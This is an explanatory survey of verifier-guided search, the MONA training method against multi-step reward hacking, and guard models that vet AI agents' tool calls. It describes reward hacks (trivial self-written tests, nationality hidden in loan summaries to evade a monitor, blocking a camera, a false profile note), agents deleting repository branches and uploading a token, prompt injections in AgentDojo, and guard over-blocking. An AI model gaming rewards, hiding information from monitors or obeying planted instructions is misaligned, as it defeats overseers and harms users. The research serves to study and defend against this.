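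*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models each PRM score as the true value plus a fixed bias and random noise, and derives a lower bound on the chance that greedy selection picks a hopeless partial solution. The bound rises with the number of hopeless candidates and falls with the number of promising ones, so extra sampling helps only if it adds enough promising candidates to outweigh the additional hopeless ones. This is least likely with a weak policy.

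The risk also grows with depth. If each check has a 5% chance of discarding the last promising path, the search has a 54% chance of keeping a promising path through 12 checks and an 81% chance through four. A wider beam helps because bad candidates would have to fill every place in it to push out the promising ones. Fewer checks also help, but they leave the policy's own errors uncorrected for longer, the problem that the perfect verifier avoided.

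Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, observed the effect with two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured the percentage of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, beam search guided by a PRM was more than 20 points ahead of plain sampling with a single finished solution. It was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points.

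Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches that used a verifier trained to predict the final outcome. In 77% to 89% of them, the policy wrote a partial solution that could still have reached the right answer, but the search discarded every such solution at some step. Their measure favors plain sampling, since a user who needs one answer still has to find the right one among the 32. But it shows that the search removed good solutions along with bad ones.

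Small verifier errors can add up even if the search never accepts an invalid step. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a policy writes the letters a, b and c at random, and c is forbidden. The verifier slightly overrates any text that ends in a. If it overrates such texts by 10% and the search picks each letter in proportion to the scores, a appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This would be hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 there are about 238 too many a's, nearly five times the standard deviation. Every text is still valid, but the mix of outputs is skewed.

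In another of their examples, the verifier's score lags one step behind, so it can't help choose the current step but can show that the previous one was bad. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the search delete its latest step with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, this prevents errors from growing with length. An agent can use this method only for actions it can undo.

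### Treating the scores as uncertain

The remedy from Joo and Klabjan leaves both the policy and the PRM as they are and changes which candidates survive. They assume that similar partial solutions tend to share the same scoring error, so keeping several of them is a bet on one score. Their search keeps the set of candidates that maximises

(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities)

The similarities range from 0 to 1 and cover every ordered pair of candidates in the set, including each candidate with itself. B reflects how far off the scores could be, and the search estimates it from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

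With B = 0.5 and two places in the beam, two nearly identical candidates that score 0.90 and 0.88 have similarities that add up to 4, giving the pair a value of 1.78 − 0.5 · √4 = 0.78. Replacing the second with an unrelated candidate that scores 0.75 raises the value to 1.65 − 0.5 · √2, or about 0.94. This search therefore keeps the unrelated pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the near-duplicates.

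Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search. Small test sets inflate these figures. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. On MATH500, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 points over ordinary beam search and from 0.4 to 4.4 points over best-of-N. A test with artificial noise supports the explanation more directly. On 100 problems, strong noise in the scores reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by 12.7% and that of the new method by only 1.4%.

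### A theory of the best interval

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (GRACE), try to calculate when each interval is best. Their g runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a single check of the whole solution to 1 for a check after every step. Finer checks cost more, so a budget C pays for fewer candidate solutions:

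N = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g)

Writing one solution takes C_gen compute, and checking it takes c₀ + c₁g, where a larger g means finer checks. Finer checks are assumed to be more accurate, but they leave less compute for generating candidates. The best g balances the gain in accuracy against the loss of candidates. This trade-off implies a threshold compute budget: coarse checks are better below it, and fine checks are better above it.

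Chen and colleagues found the reverse, that checks can be less frequent when the budget is larger. The results may conflict because the two searches work differently. GRACE generates N complete solutions and uses the checks only to choose among them, so no check can discard a promising path halfway. GRACE also assumes that finer checks are more accurate, which excludes the possibility that frequent checks mostly add noise.

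The derivation also has problems. Krasniqi and colleagues define "difficulty" as the chance that a random solution is right, so a high number means an easy problem. Their threshold falls as this number rises, which means easier problems have lower thresholds, but they conclude that harder ones do. In their formula, the threshold also rises as fine checks become more accurate, although better fine checks should become worthwhile sooner.

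Their experiments are more useful than the formula. On hard MATH500 problems, beam search with a PRM beat best-of-N by 43.8% to 41.2% with four candidates and by 63.1% to 55.4% with 32. On easy problems, beam search did worse than best-of-N with both budgets, even though Krasniqi and colleagues write that fine-grained checks do better at high budgets regardless of difficulty. Removing errors early helps more when there are more of them, which fits Chen and colleagues' results across the difficulty levels of MATH500, but not their results on AIME.

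### Choosing which steps to check

All these searches check at regular intervals. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small model to determine when a coding agent needs a check. This 4-billion-parameter verifier scores the action the agent proposes. If the score is high, the action runs; otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one. The paper tests this method with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

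| Checks | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, agent judges its own proposals | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, small untrained verifier | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| 3.4% of steps, small trained verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The gain from selective checks is about nine issues, and scores varied by around a percentage point between runs, so the results are modest evidence that selective checks improve performance. They are stronger evidence that checking every step wastes money. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, which scored 72.6% without checks, 72.7% when it judged its own proposals at every step, and 74.3% with selective checks.

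Frequent checks could also do harm. On 202 of the issues, the agent resolved 72.3% when one trained verifier intervened on 0.5% of the steps and 67.2% when the verifier intervened on all of them, slightly below the 68.5% without any checks. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because they had trained the verifier on clearly different actions from weak and strong models, but in use it had to rank proposals from a single model that might differ only in detail. Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asking for diverse ones didn't help either. The agent then resolved only about 70% of the issues, apparently because the request disrupted its move from exploring the code to fixing it.

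The timing of the checks seems to matter more than their number. In single runs on all 500 issues, checking every five steps scored 75.0%, no better than with no checks. Checking only in the closing phase of each task covered 4% of the steps and scored 76.6%. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every three, five or seven steps with checks triggered by learned events. The regular checks cost more on both benchmarks, and accuracy was also notably lower with them on WebArena, a set of web tasks.

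Selective checking uses a score from the same imperfect verifier to decide whether to look closer, so a bad action that the verifier overrates runs without any comparison. None of these accuracy figures measure this weakness.

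## Plans whose value shows only later

A search guided by step scores can discard a plan whose early steps show little progress. The optimisation horizon used in training can also affect how likely the policy is to attempt such plans. With a long horizon, a step gets credit for everything it makes possible later, including elaborate ways of cheating as well as good plans. With the shortest horizon, a step gets credit for a later benefit only if the overseer foresees it.

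Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose the short horizon as a safety measure. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), training adjusts each step without looking ahead, using ratings from an overseer who does look ahead.

### Short-sighted training and agents that plan

Myopic optimisation restricts what training rewards, but the model can still plan. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An overseer can even encourage planning by rating each action on its expected long-term effect, because an agent that works out those effects will earn better ratings.

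Planning can also happen inside a single step. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, describes an agent that thinks unobserved for five hours and then proposes to send one email. Training counts as short-sighted in Byrnes's sense if the overseer rates the proposal before anyone sends the email and if the update affects only the thinking since the previous step. The agent could still have spent all five hours on strategy.

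A short horizon may not keep an agent's goals short-term either. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, whether the episodes are long or are short but aim to produce long-term optimisation. An overseer who rewards foresight in short episodes may be giving the agent this second kind of training.

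*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a more speculative worry about agents that care only about their own episode. In one of its thought experiments, an agent can press a button that takes 1 point from it and gives 10 points to the agent in the previous episode. A second button gives the agent 1 point and ends the sequence. If every agent presses the first button, each except the last ends up with 9 points. An agent that expects similar agents to choose as it does might therefore press the first button for selfish reasons, and its behaviour would look far-sighted.

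### Hacks that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high total reward. The strategy needs at least two of those steps, and no single step is enough alone. A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that could influence what it does next.

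The booking agent could do either. Skipping the user's confirmation and buying the ticket is a single-step hack if the judge still gives the purchase full marks. If the judge instead compares the ticket with the preferences in the user's profile, and the agent can edit the profile, it could add a false note that the user accepts only direct flights, then buy the $320 ticket. The note earns nothing by itself, but the $320 ticket would score poorly without it.

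The usual remedy for reward hacking, changing the reward, works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour. Multi-step hacks are often harder to notice because there are more possible sequences of actions and early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones. They can also lead to situations that no human has seen before. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer would not recognise the hack.

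### Four training objectives

Here sᵢ is the state at step i, aᵢ is the action, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Each objective below is the quantity that training adjusts aᵢ to maximise.

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …], up to the end of the trajectory.
- **Myopic optimisation:** r(sᵢ, aᵢ).
- **MONA:** rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ), where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.
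- **M-step version:** E[rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ·rᴵ(sᵢ₊ᴹ, aᵢ₊ᴹ)] + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁, aᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁).

The M-step version lies between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. It counts rewards up to a horizon and ignores later ones, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula includes M + 1 immediate rewards, but in the experiments a horizon of 1 means MONA.

The table applies the first three objectives to the booking agent after the direct-flight search, with invented numbers. A search carries a penalty of 0.1 for the time it takes, and the overseer expects the one-stop search to be worth 0.8.

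| Next action | Ordinary (now + later) | Myopic (now) | MONA (now + forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $320 ticket | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Search one-stop flights | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 |
| Add the false note to the profile | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the false note, which leads to full reward without the work of searching. Myopic optimisation favours the expensive ticket because it doesn't count the later benefit of a search. MONA favours the search. The overseer gives the note no approval because it doesn't seem to help, so the overseer doesn't have to realise that the note is part of a hack.

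### Why the incentive disappears

The argument for MONA has five premises:

1. Training reinforces an action according to the reward that the update credits to it.
2. Under MONA, this credit consists only of the immediate reward and the approval.
3. The overseer gives the approval without observing what the action later leads to.
4. A multi-step hack needs a preparatory step whose payoff arrives only with a later step.
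5. The overseer sees no benefit in that preparatory step.

The preparatory step therefore earns no extra reward and usually takes time or effort, so even an agent that could work out the whole hack has no reason to learn the step.

The fifth premise doesn't require the overseer to detect the hack, but it can still fail, because the overseer may approve of the false note if it looks like helpful record-keeping. Whether the third premise holds depends on how the developer produces the approval.

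Farquhar and colleagues prove part of the argument with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. By an earlier theorem, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action through X to a reward in its objective. For ordinary reinforcement learning there is a path to every later reward rⱼ:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

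The agent therefore has an incentive to control all the states and rewards from step i onwards. In the diagram for MONA, the objective for aᵢ contains only the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend only on sᵢ. The agent has an incentive to control sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but none of the later states or rewards.

The proof is short because the diagram already contains the main assumption, that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. The theorem also shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading a human rater that a bad action is good.

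Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. An agent might still stumble on the preparatory step because that step is also rewarded in the short term. A model might also have acquired goals elsewhere that lead it to hack even if this training doesn't encourage it.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments they designed to invite multi-step hacks. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

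**Writing tests, then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness but did not consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The code earned a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer because, without this instruction, it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

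After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a hack. Asked to sort a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote code that returned a constant. It earned high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. It also tried hacks during training, but the training did not reinforce them.

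The length penalty probably strengthened the hack, because easy tests allow very short code. The penalty took 0.2 to 1.0 points from a typical answer, and passing every test earned only 1, though Farquhar and colleagues call the penalty small. A milder penalty might have produced less hacking, but the basic incentive to write easy tests would remain.

**Summarising and deciding on loans.** The agent summarised a synthetic loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted an agent that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. With +1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

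The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to encode the information in the wording of the summary without stating it. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the same change hardly affected its score.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

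To check whether the hack needed two coordinated steps, they also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy could exploit the hidden information nearly as well as the agent, so the hack depended mostly on the summary. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests it had learned to read its own summaries.

The task was easy for MONA in one respect, because the model could already summarise well enough for the decisions to be good. Training gave it no reason to write a more useful summary, since the only reward for the first step was the monitor's penalty.

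**Blocking a camera.** The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, after which the camera ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view, it can put both boxes into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra point always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

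The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, sometimes with random noise added. With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box. It hacked more often as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

In another test, the agent started with a policy that always hacked. MONA removed the hacking in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This supports the claim that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, as well as steering exploration away from hacks. But the grid has a near-perfect overseer, whose approval comes from a reward that penalises the second box. The grid is a good test of the horizon's effect, but it provides little evidence about an overseer who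 has never thought of the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidding agents to collude across a series of auctions. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

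In a further loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The multi-step hack returned. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without stating it.

The frozen copy had replaced the agent's future self. A summary with hidden information led to a higher-scoring decision, and the first step received that score through the approval. The training was still short-sighted, but the third premise no longer held.

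Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
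| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack will produce it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and uses the result | Becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

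They expect the second method often to be the right one, and they used it in the main experiments.

Many step scores from earlier sections belong in the lower half of this table. Value estimates from restarts, for example, measure outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues exclude such automatically generated step labels. The labels do little harm in mathematics, where a wrong answer rarely passes the final check. But when an agent can influence its own evaluation, they can reward the step that prepared a successful hack. PRO-CUA's judge of proposed clicks is closer to the top of the table because it rates each action before it happens.

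Real overseers are less accurate than the value function in the camera grid. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that function with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action leads to intended behaviour and the other whether it leads to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. Heath first confirmed the original result using data DeepMind had released for a neural-network version of the experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

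The best run with learned approval also showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and mostly failed at the task. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to block a camera first. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might restore the intended behaviour or bring back the hack. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking, so the experiment doesn't test MONA's main promise, which is to prevent hacks that the overseer cannot recognise.

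### Choosing the size of a step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so choosing the step size is a safety decision. Farquhar and colleagues give two upper limits. A step should be no larger than the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately. It should also be safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural starting point, but a very capable agent may require smaller steps to stay within these limits.

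The two limits can differ. An overseer can easily understand a command that deletes a company's database, but reviewing it afterward would be too late to prevent unacceptable harm. A long report may do no direct harm but still be too complicated to evaluate as one unit.

In the booking task, a developer could treat the profile edit and the purchase as one step or two. If they are one step, the false note gets credit for the purchase even under myopic optimisation, and the multi-step hack becomes a single-step hack. Smaller steps remove that credit, but they require more judgements, and the overseer may find it hard to see how a very small action, such as one click, is useful.

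Much like enlarging the step, lengthening the horizon generally makes the agent more capable but gives it more room for multi-step hacks. The range of safe horizons depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a variant of the camera grid where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the researchers could use a longer horizon before hacking appeared. A developer won't normally know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

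Looking further ahead doesn't always improve an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent pursues a reward at the second step and then incurs a large loss at the third. Intermediate horizons also make it hard to predict which behaviour the training will favour, because the rewards within the horizon depend on the agent's next actions, which the same training is changing.

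### The cost of needing the overseer's foresight

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer rating the move at the time would have given it little or no approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

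In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. Most tasks for agents have less reliable rewards. If an agent earns a high score with a strategy that nobody understands, it may have found a better method or an error in the scoring. The overseer may be unable to tell which, and MONA discourages both.

The overseer only has to recognise good actions, not be able to produce them all. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the resulting agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval is based on the value of the best possible policy, MONA learns an optimal policy for the task. That second condition is demanding, since no human could have supplied those values for Move 37, for example.

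Exploration has a similar problem on a smaller scale. An overseer will readily approve of checking one-stop flights before buying a ticket, but may not approve when a coding agent opens an apparently unrelated file, even if the file turns out to contain the fault. Approval of useful exploration is more likely if the agent explains its reasons before the overseer rates the action. But an agent that learns to explain well may also learn to persuade, which makes single-step hacking more likely.

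None of the three experiments measures how much ability MONA gives up on hard tasks. The designers knew the honest strategy in each environment, and the overseer never had to judge a plan beyond human understanding. MONA did better on the held-out coding tests because the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was optimising a faulty reward. With a reliable reward, that agent would probably have done at least as well as MONA.

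Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss them. If developers use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent against an imperfect monitor, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

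### Approval-directed agents and Ngo's objections

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead chooses whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, even if the overseer cannot see why that action works.

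Christiano expected approval to fail more gently than a badly specified goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction because correction would interfere with the goal, whereas an agent with a careless overseer would only do careless work, which the overseer could correct at the next step. Christiano also acknowledged that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, which is the limit that move 37 illustrates.

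*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organisation Ought, later applied a related idea to machine learning in general. Ought argued for dividing work into steps that people can understand and supervising the reasoning directly. It expected this to help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where developers have no outcomes to train on, and to prevent powerful systems from gaming outcome measures. MONA addresses the same concern about outcomes, but it can leave the reasoning inside a step opaque.

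One of Richard Ngo's 2020 arguments against myopic training is that an overseer who rates actions without seeing their results has to predict the benefits of everything the agent should learn, and so may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognise a won game. Ngo thought that if they had first needed to understand the value of every move, the program might have arrived years or decades later.

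Ngo also argued that myopic training has no special safety advantage, because any approval function F can become an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = F(s, a) − γ · max F(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that maximises its total R over the trajectory should take the action with the highest F in every state, just as a myopic agent would. The subtracted term cancels the approval available at the next step, so the agent gains nothing by steering towards states where approval is easy to earn. Myopic and far-sighted training can therefore lead to the same best behaviour.

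Defenders of approval replied that this conversion is wasteful, because approval already tells the agent which action to prefer, whereas with R the agent has to learn this again from a sequence of rewards. They also argued that the choice of feedback matters more in practice than the mathematical equivalence, because a small error in a reward for results can make a catastrophic strategy worthwhile, while a small error in a person's approval of single actions is much less likely to do so. Ngo doubted that a useful overseer could approve of actions without estimating their results, and those estimates would bring back the same errors.

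Farquhar and colleagues resolved part of this dispute by keeping the feedback fixed and changing only the horizon. The hacks disappeared, so the horizon matters when the feedback is imperfect. This is compatible with Ngo's equivalence, which involves changing the reward as well as the horizon.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to test. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain persuasive propaganda. The overseer has to imagine the rest of the book to judge how useful the first paragraph is. If it does so in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade the overseer. If it uses less detail, it cannot reward plans that depend on details, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them. Defenders replied that the overseer could be a more capable system than the agent, such as several copies of the agent with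 more time to think. Neither side had experiments with agents capable enough to settle the question.

Ngo discussed a compromise in which the overseer waits for the end of a trajectory and then rates each action separately. This lets the overseer see delayed benefits, but if the trajectory has misled the overseer, the overseer will approve every step that contributed to the deception. The loan experiment with the frozen copy somewhat supports this concern, since basing approval on results was enough to bring the hack back.

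Byrnes wrote about an earlier version of the same idea and added "MONA" to the essay's title in September 2025. Byrnes accepts that the method solves one problem, in which training reinforces an agent's small, unnoticed attempts to gain power because they help with the task. But Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be "not just “big” but potentially infinite", meaning that a powerful AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important. Byrnes also argues that an agent that thinks for a long time within each step will learn to plan, invent strategies and predict how its overseer will react. If it has acquired the wrong goals, it could use those abilities to start a harmful plan with a single approved step.

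Byrnes bases these objections on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and says they may not apply to systems built on language models. The objections also concern plans that an agent makes itself. When a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the plan is the user's, and changing the agent's optimisation horizon does not remove it.

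## Checking each action before it runs

The optimisation horizon affects which actions an agent learns to take. A guard model decides whether a particular action goes ahead, regardless of who planned it. Wrongly approving a tool call can do permanent harm, because an agent cannot unsend an email or restore a file that has no backup. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent's actions can also have effects that never appear in the code, so reviewing the finished work may not reveal what happened.

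Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents had taken more initiative than the user intended, and nobody had attacked them.

Irreversible actions are rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is an average of one call in 125, which a guard has to examine closely without delaying the other 124.

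### What a guard receives and what follows a refusal

The guard comes between the agent's request for a tool call and the program that executes it. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write its judgement as

y = f(a, H, u, T)

where a is the proposed action, H is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request and T describes the available tools.

Some deployed guards get less information than this. Anthropic tested alternatives before limiting Claude Code's classifier to the user's messages and the tool calls. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' outputs also made the results worse. The coding tool Cursor instead lets its guard open files. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a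 command like "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Opening the file lets the guard check, but it also exposes the guard to any hostile text inside.

When the guard blocks an action, the system can end the run, ask the user, or tell the agent why and let it try something else. Mou and colleagues compared two of these options, ending the run and giving the agent feedback. Their guard, TS-Guard, checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action follows from an attack, and whether the action is safe. A second component, TS-Flow, passes the results to the agent with a short analysis. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as banking and email in which some tool outputs contain planted instructions (prompt injection).

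| Response to an unsafe action | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Give feedback and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback prevented almost as many attacks as ending the run and let the agent complete twice as many tasks. The agent also completed more tasks than it did with no guard, probably because an agent that follows a planted instruction often fails to finish the user's task. With a smaller agent that fell for fewer attacks, feedback left task completion unchanged at about 43%, while ending the run lowered it to 36%. The system that ended runs also had a separate filter for planted instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

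The content of the feedback also affects how often attacks succeed. On a second benchmark, 26.0% succeeded when the agent received only a safety rating, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. An agent that doesn't know why the guard refused an action may propose a variant that the guard lets through.

A full explanation could also help a badly behaved agent find a way around the guard. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Claude Code therefore tells the agent not to work around the refusal, and hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

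### Plans, actions and finished trajectories

A guard can also judge a plan before any work starts, or a trajectory after it has ended. Checking the plan happens early enough to prevent any mistake, but a plan to "find the cheapest flight and book it" doesn't specify the price or whether the user will confirm the booking. A guard that checks the purchase just before it runs has the exact flight, the payment details and the history. A review of the finished trajectory has the most evidence, but the agent has already bought the ticket, so the review is useful mainly for audits and training.

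A guard that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of guards on three benchmarks of finished trajectories and two of single actions. The results are given as F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe cases a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The table compares each guard with the general model its developers started from.

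| Guard | F1 on trajectories (base model → guard) | F1 on single actions (base model → guard) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 63.3 → 77.8 | 69.2 → 61.1 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 53.2 → 79.4 | 69.4 → 65.5 |
| TS-Guard | 53.2 → 58.4 | 69.4 → 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 63.3 → 83.3 | 69.2 → 84.1 |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent-THU judged trajectories better than their base models did, but judged single actions worse. AgentDoG's problem is over-blocking. In a further test, it recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones. The base models ran with a different prompt from the guards, which may explain part of the decline on single actions.

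A likely cause of the over-blocking is that a history containing a planted instruction looks dangerous even when the next action ignores it. Mou and colleagues found that several models made this mistake. As a guard, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe actions in a set drawn from AgentDojo. But its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, which implies that it also flagged about 62% of the 868 safe actions.

### Training a guard on matching pairs

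StepGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model that judges both single actions and finished trajectories. Since real unsafe actions are rare, Zheng and colleagues generated its training examples with a language model:

1. The model invents a task and a plan in which exactly one action is the first unsafe one.
2. It simulates the whole trajectory, including the tools' responses.
3. It keeps everything before the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one the agent declines the action, and in the other it recognises the danger and continues the task safely.
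4. It writes a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.

Suppose the booking agent opens an airline's page that contains a planted instruction to email the user's card number to a "verification" address. In the unsafe trajectory, the agent sends the email. In the two safe ones, it refuses or ignores the instruction and books the flight. All three share the same history, so the guard can tell them apart only by what the agent does next. In the harmless task, the agent might email the user an itinerary, which keeps the guard from learning that sending any email is dangerous. Adding such harmless examples raised F1 on one of the single-action benchmarks from 69.2 to 75.2.

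The first stage of training, which imitated 3,000 correct judgements, left the guard too cautious. The second stage used GRPO on 4,000 more examples. A correct judgement of safe or unsafe earned 0.5, and naming the type of risk correctly as well earned another 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also gave a larger weight to whichever class the guard was getting wrong more often. Leaving out some adjustments, the weight for safe examples is

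1 + λ · max(accuracy on unsafe − accuracy on safe, 0)

and the weight for unsafe examples reverses the subtraction. With λ = 2, as in their experiments, a guard that is 10 points less accurate on safe examples gives them a weight of 1.2. They call this method Balance-GRPO.

| Training | Safe cases judged correctly | Unsafe cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% |
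| Then GRPO with fixed extra weight on safe cases | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% |

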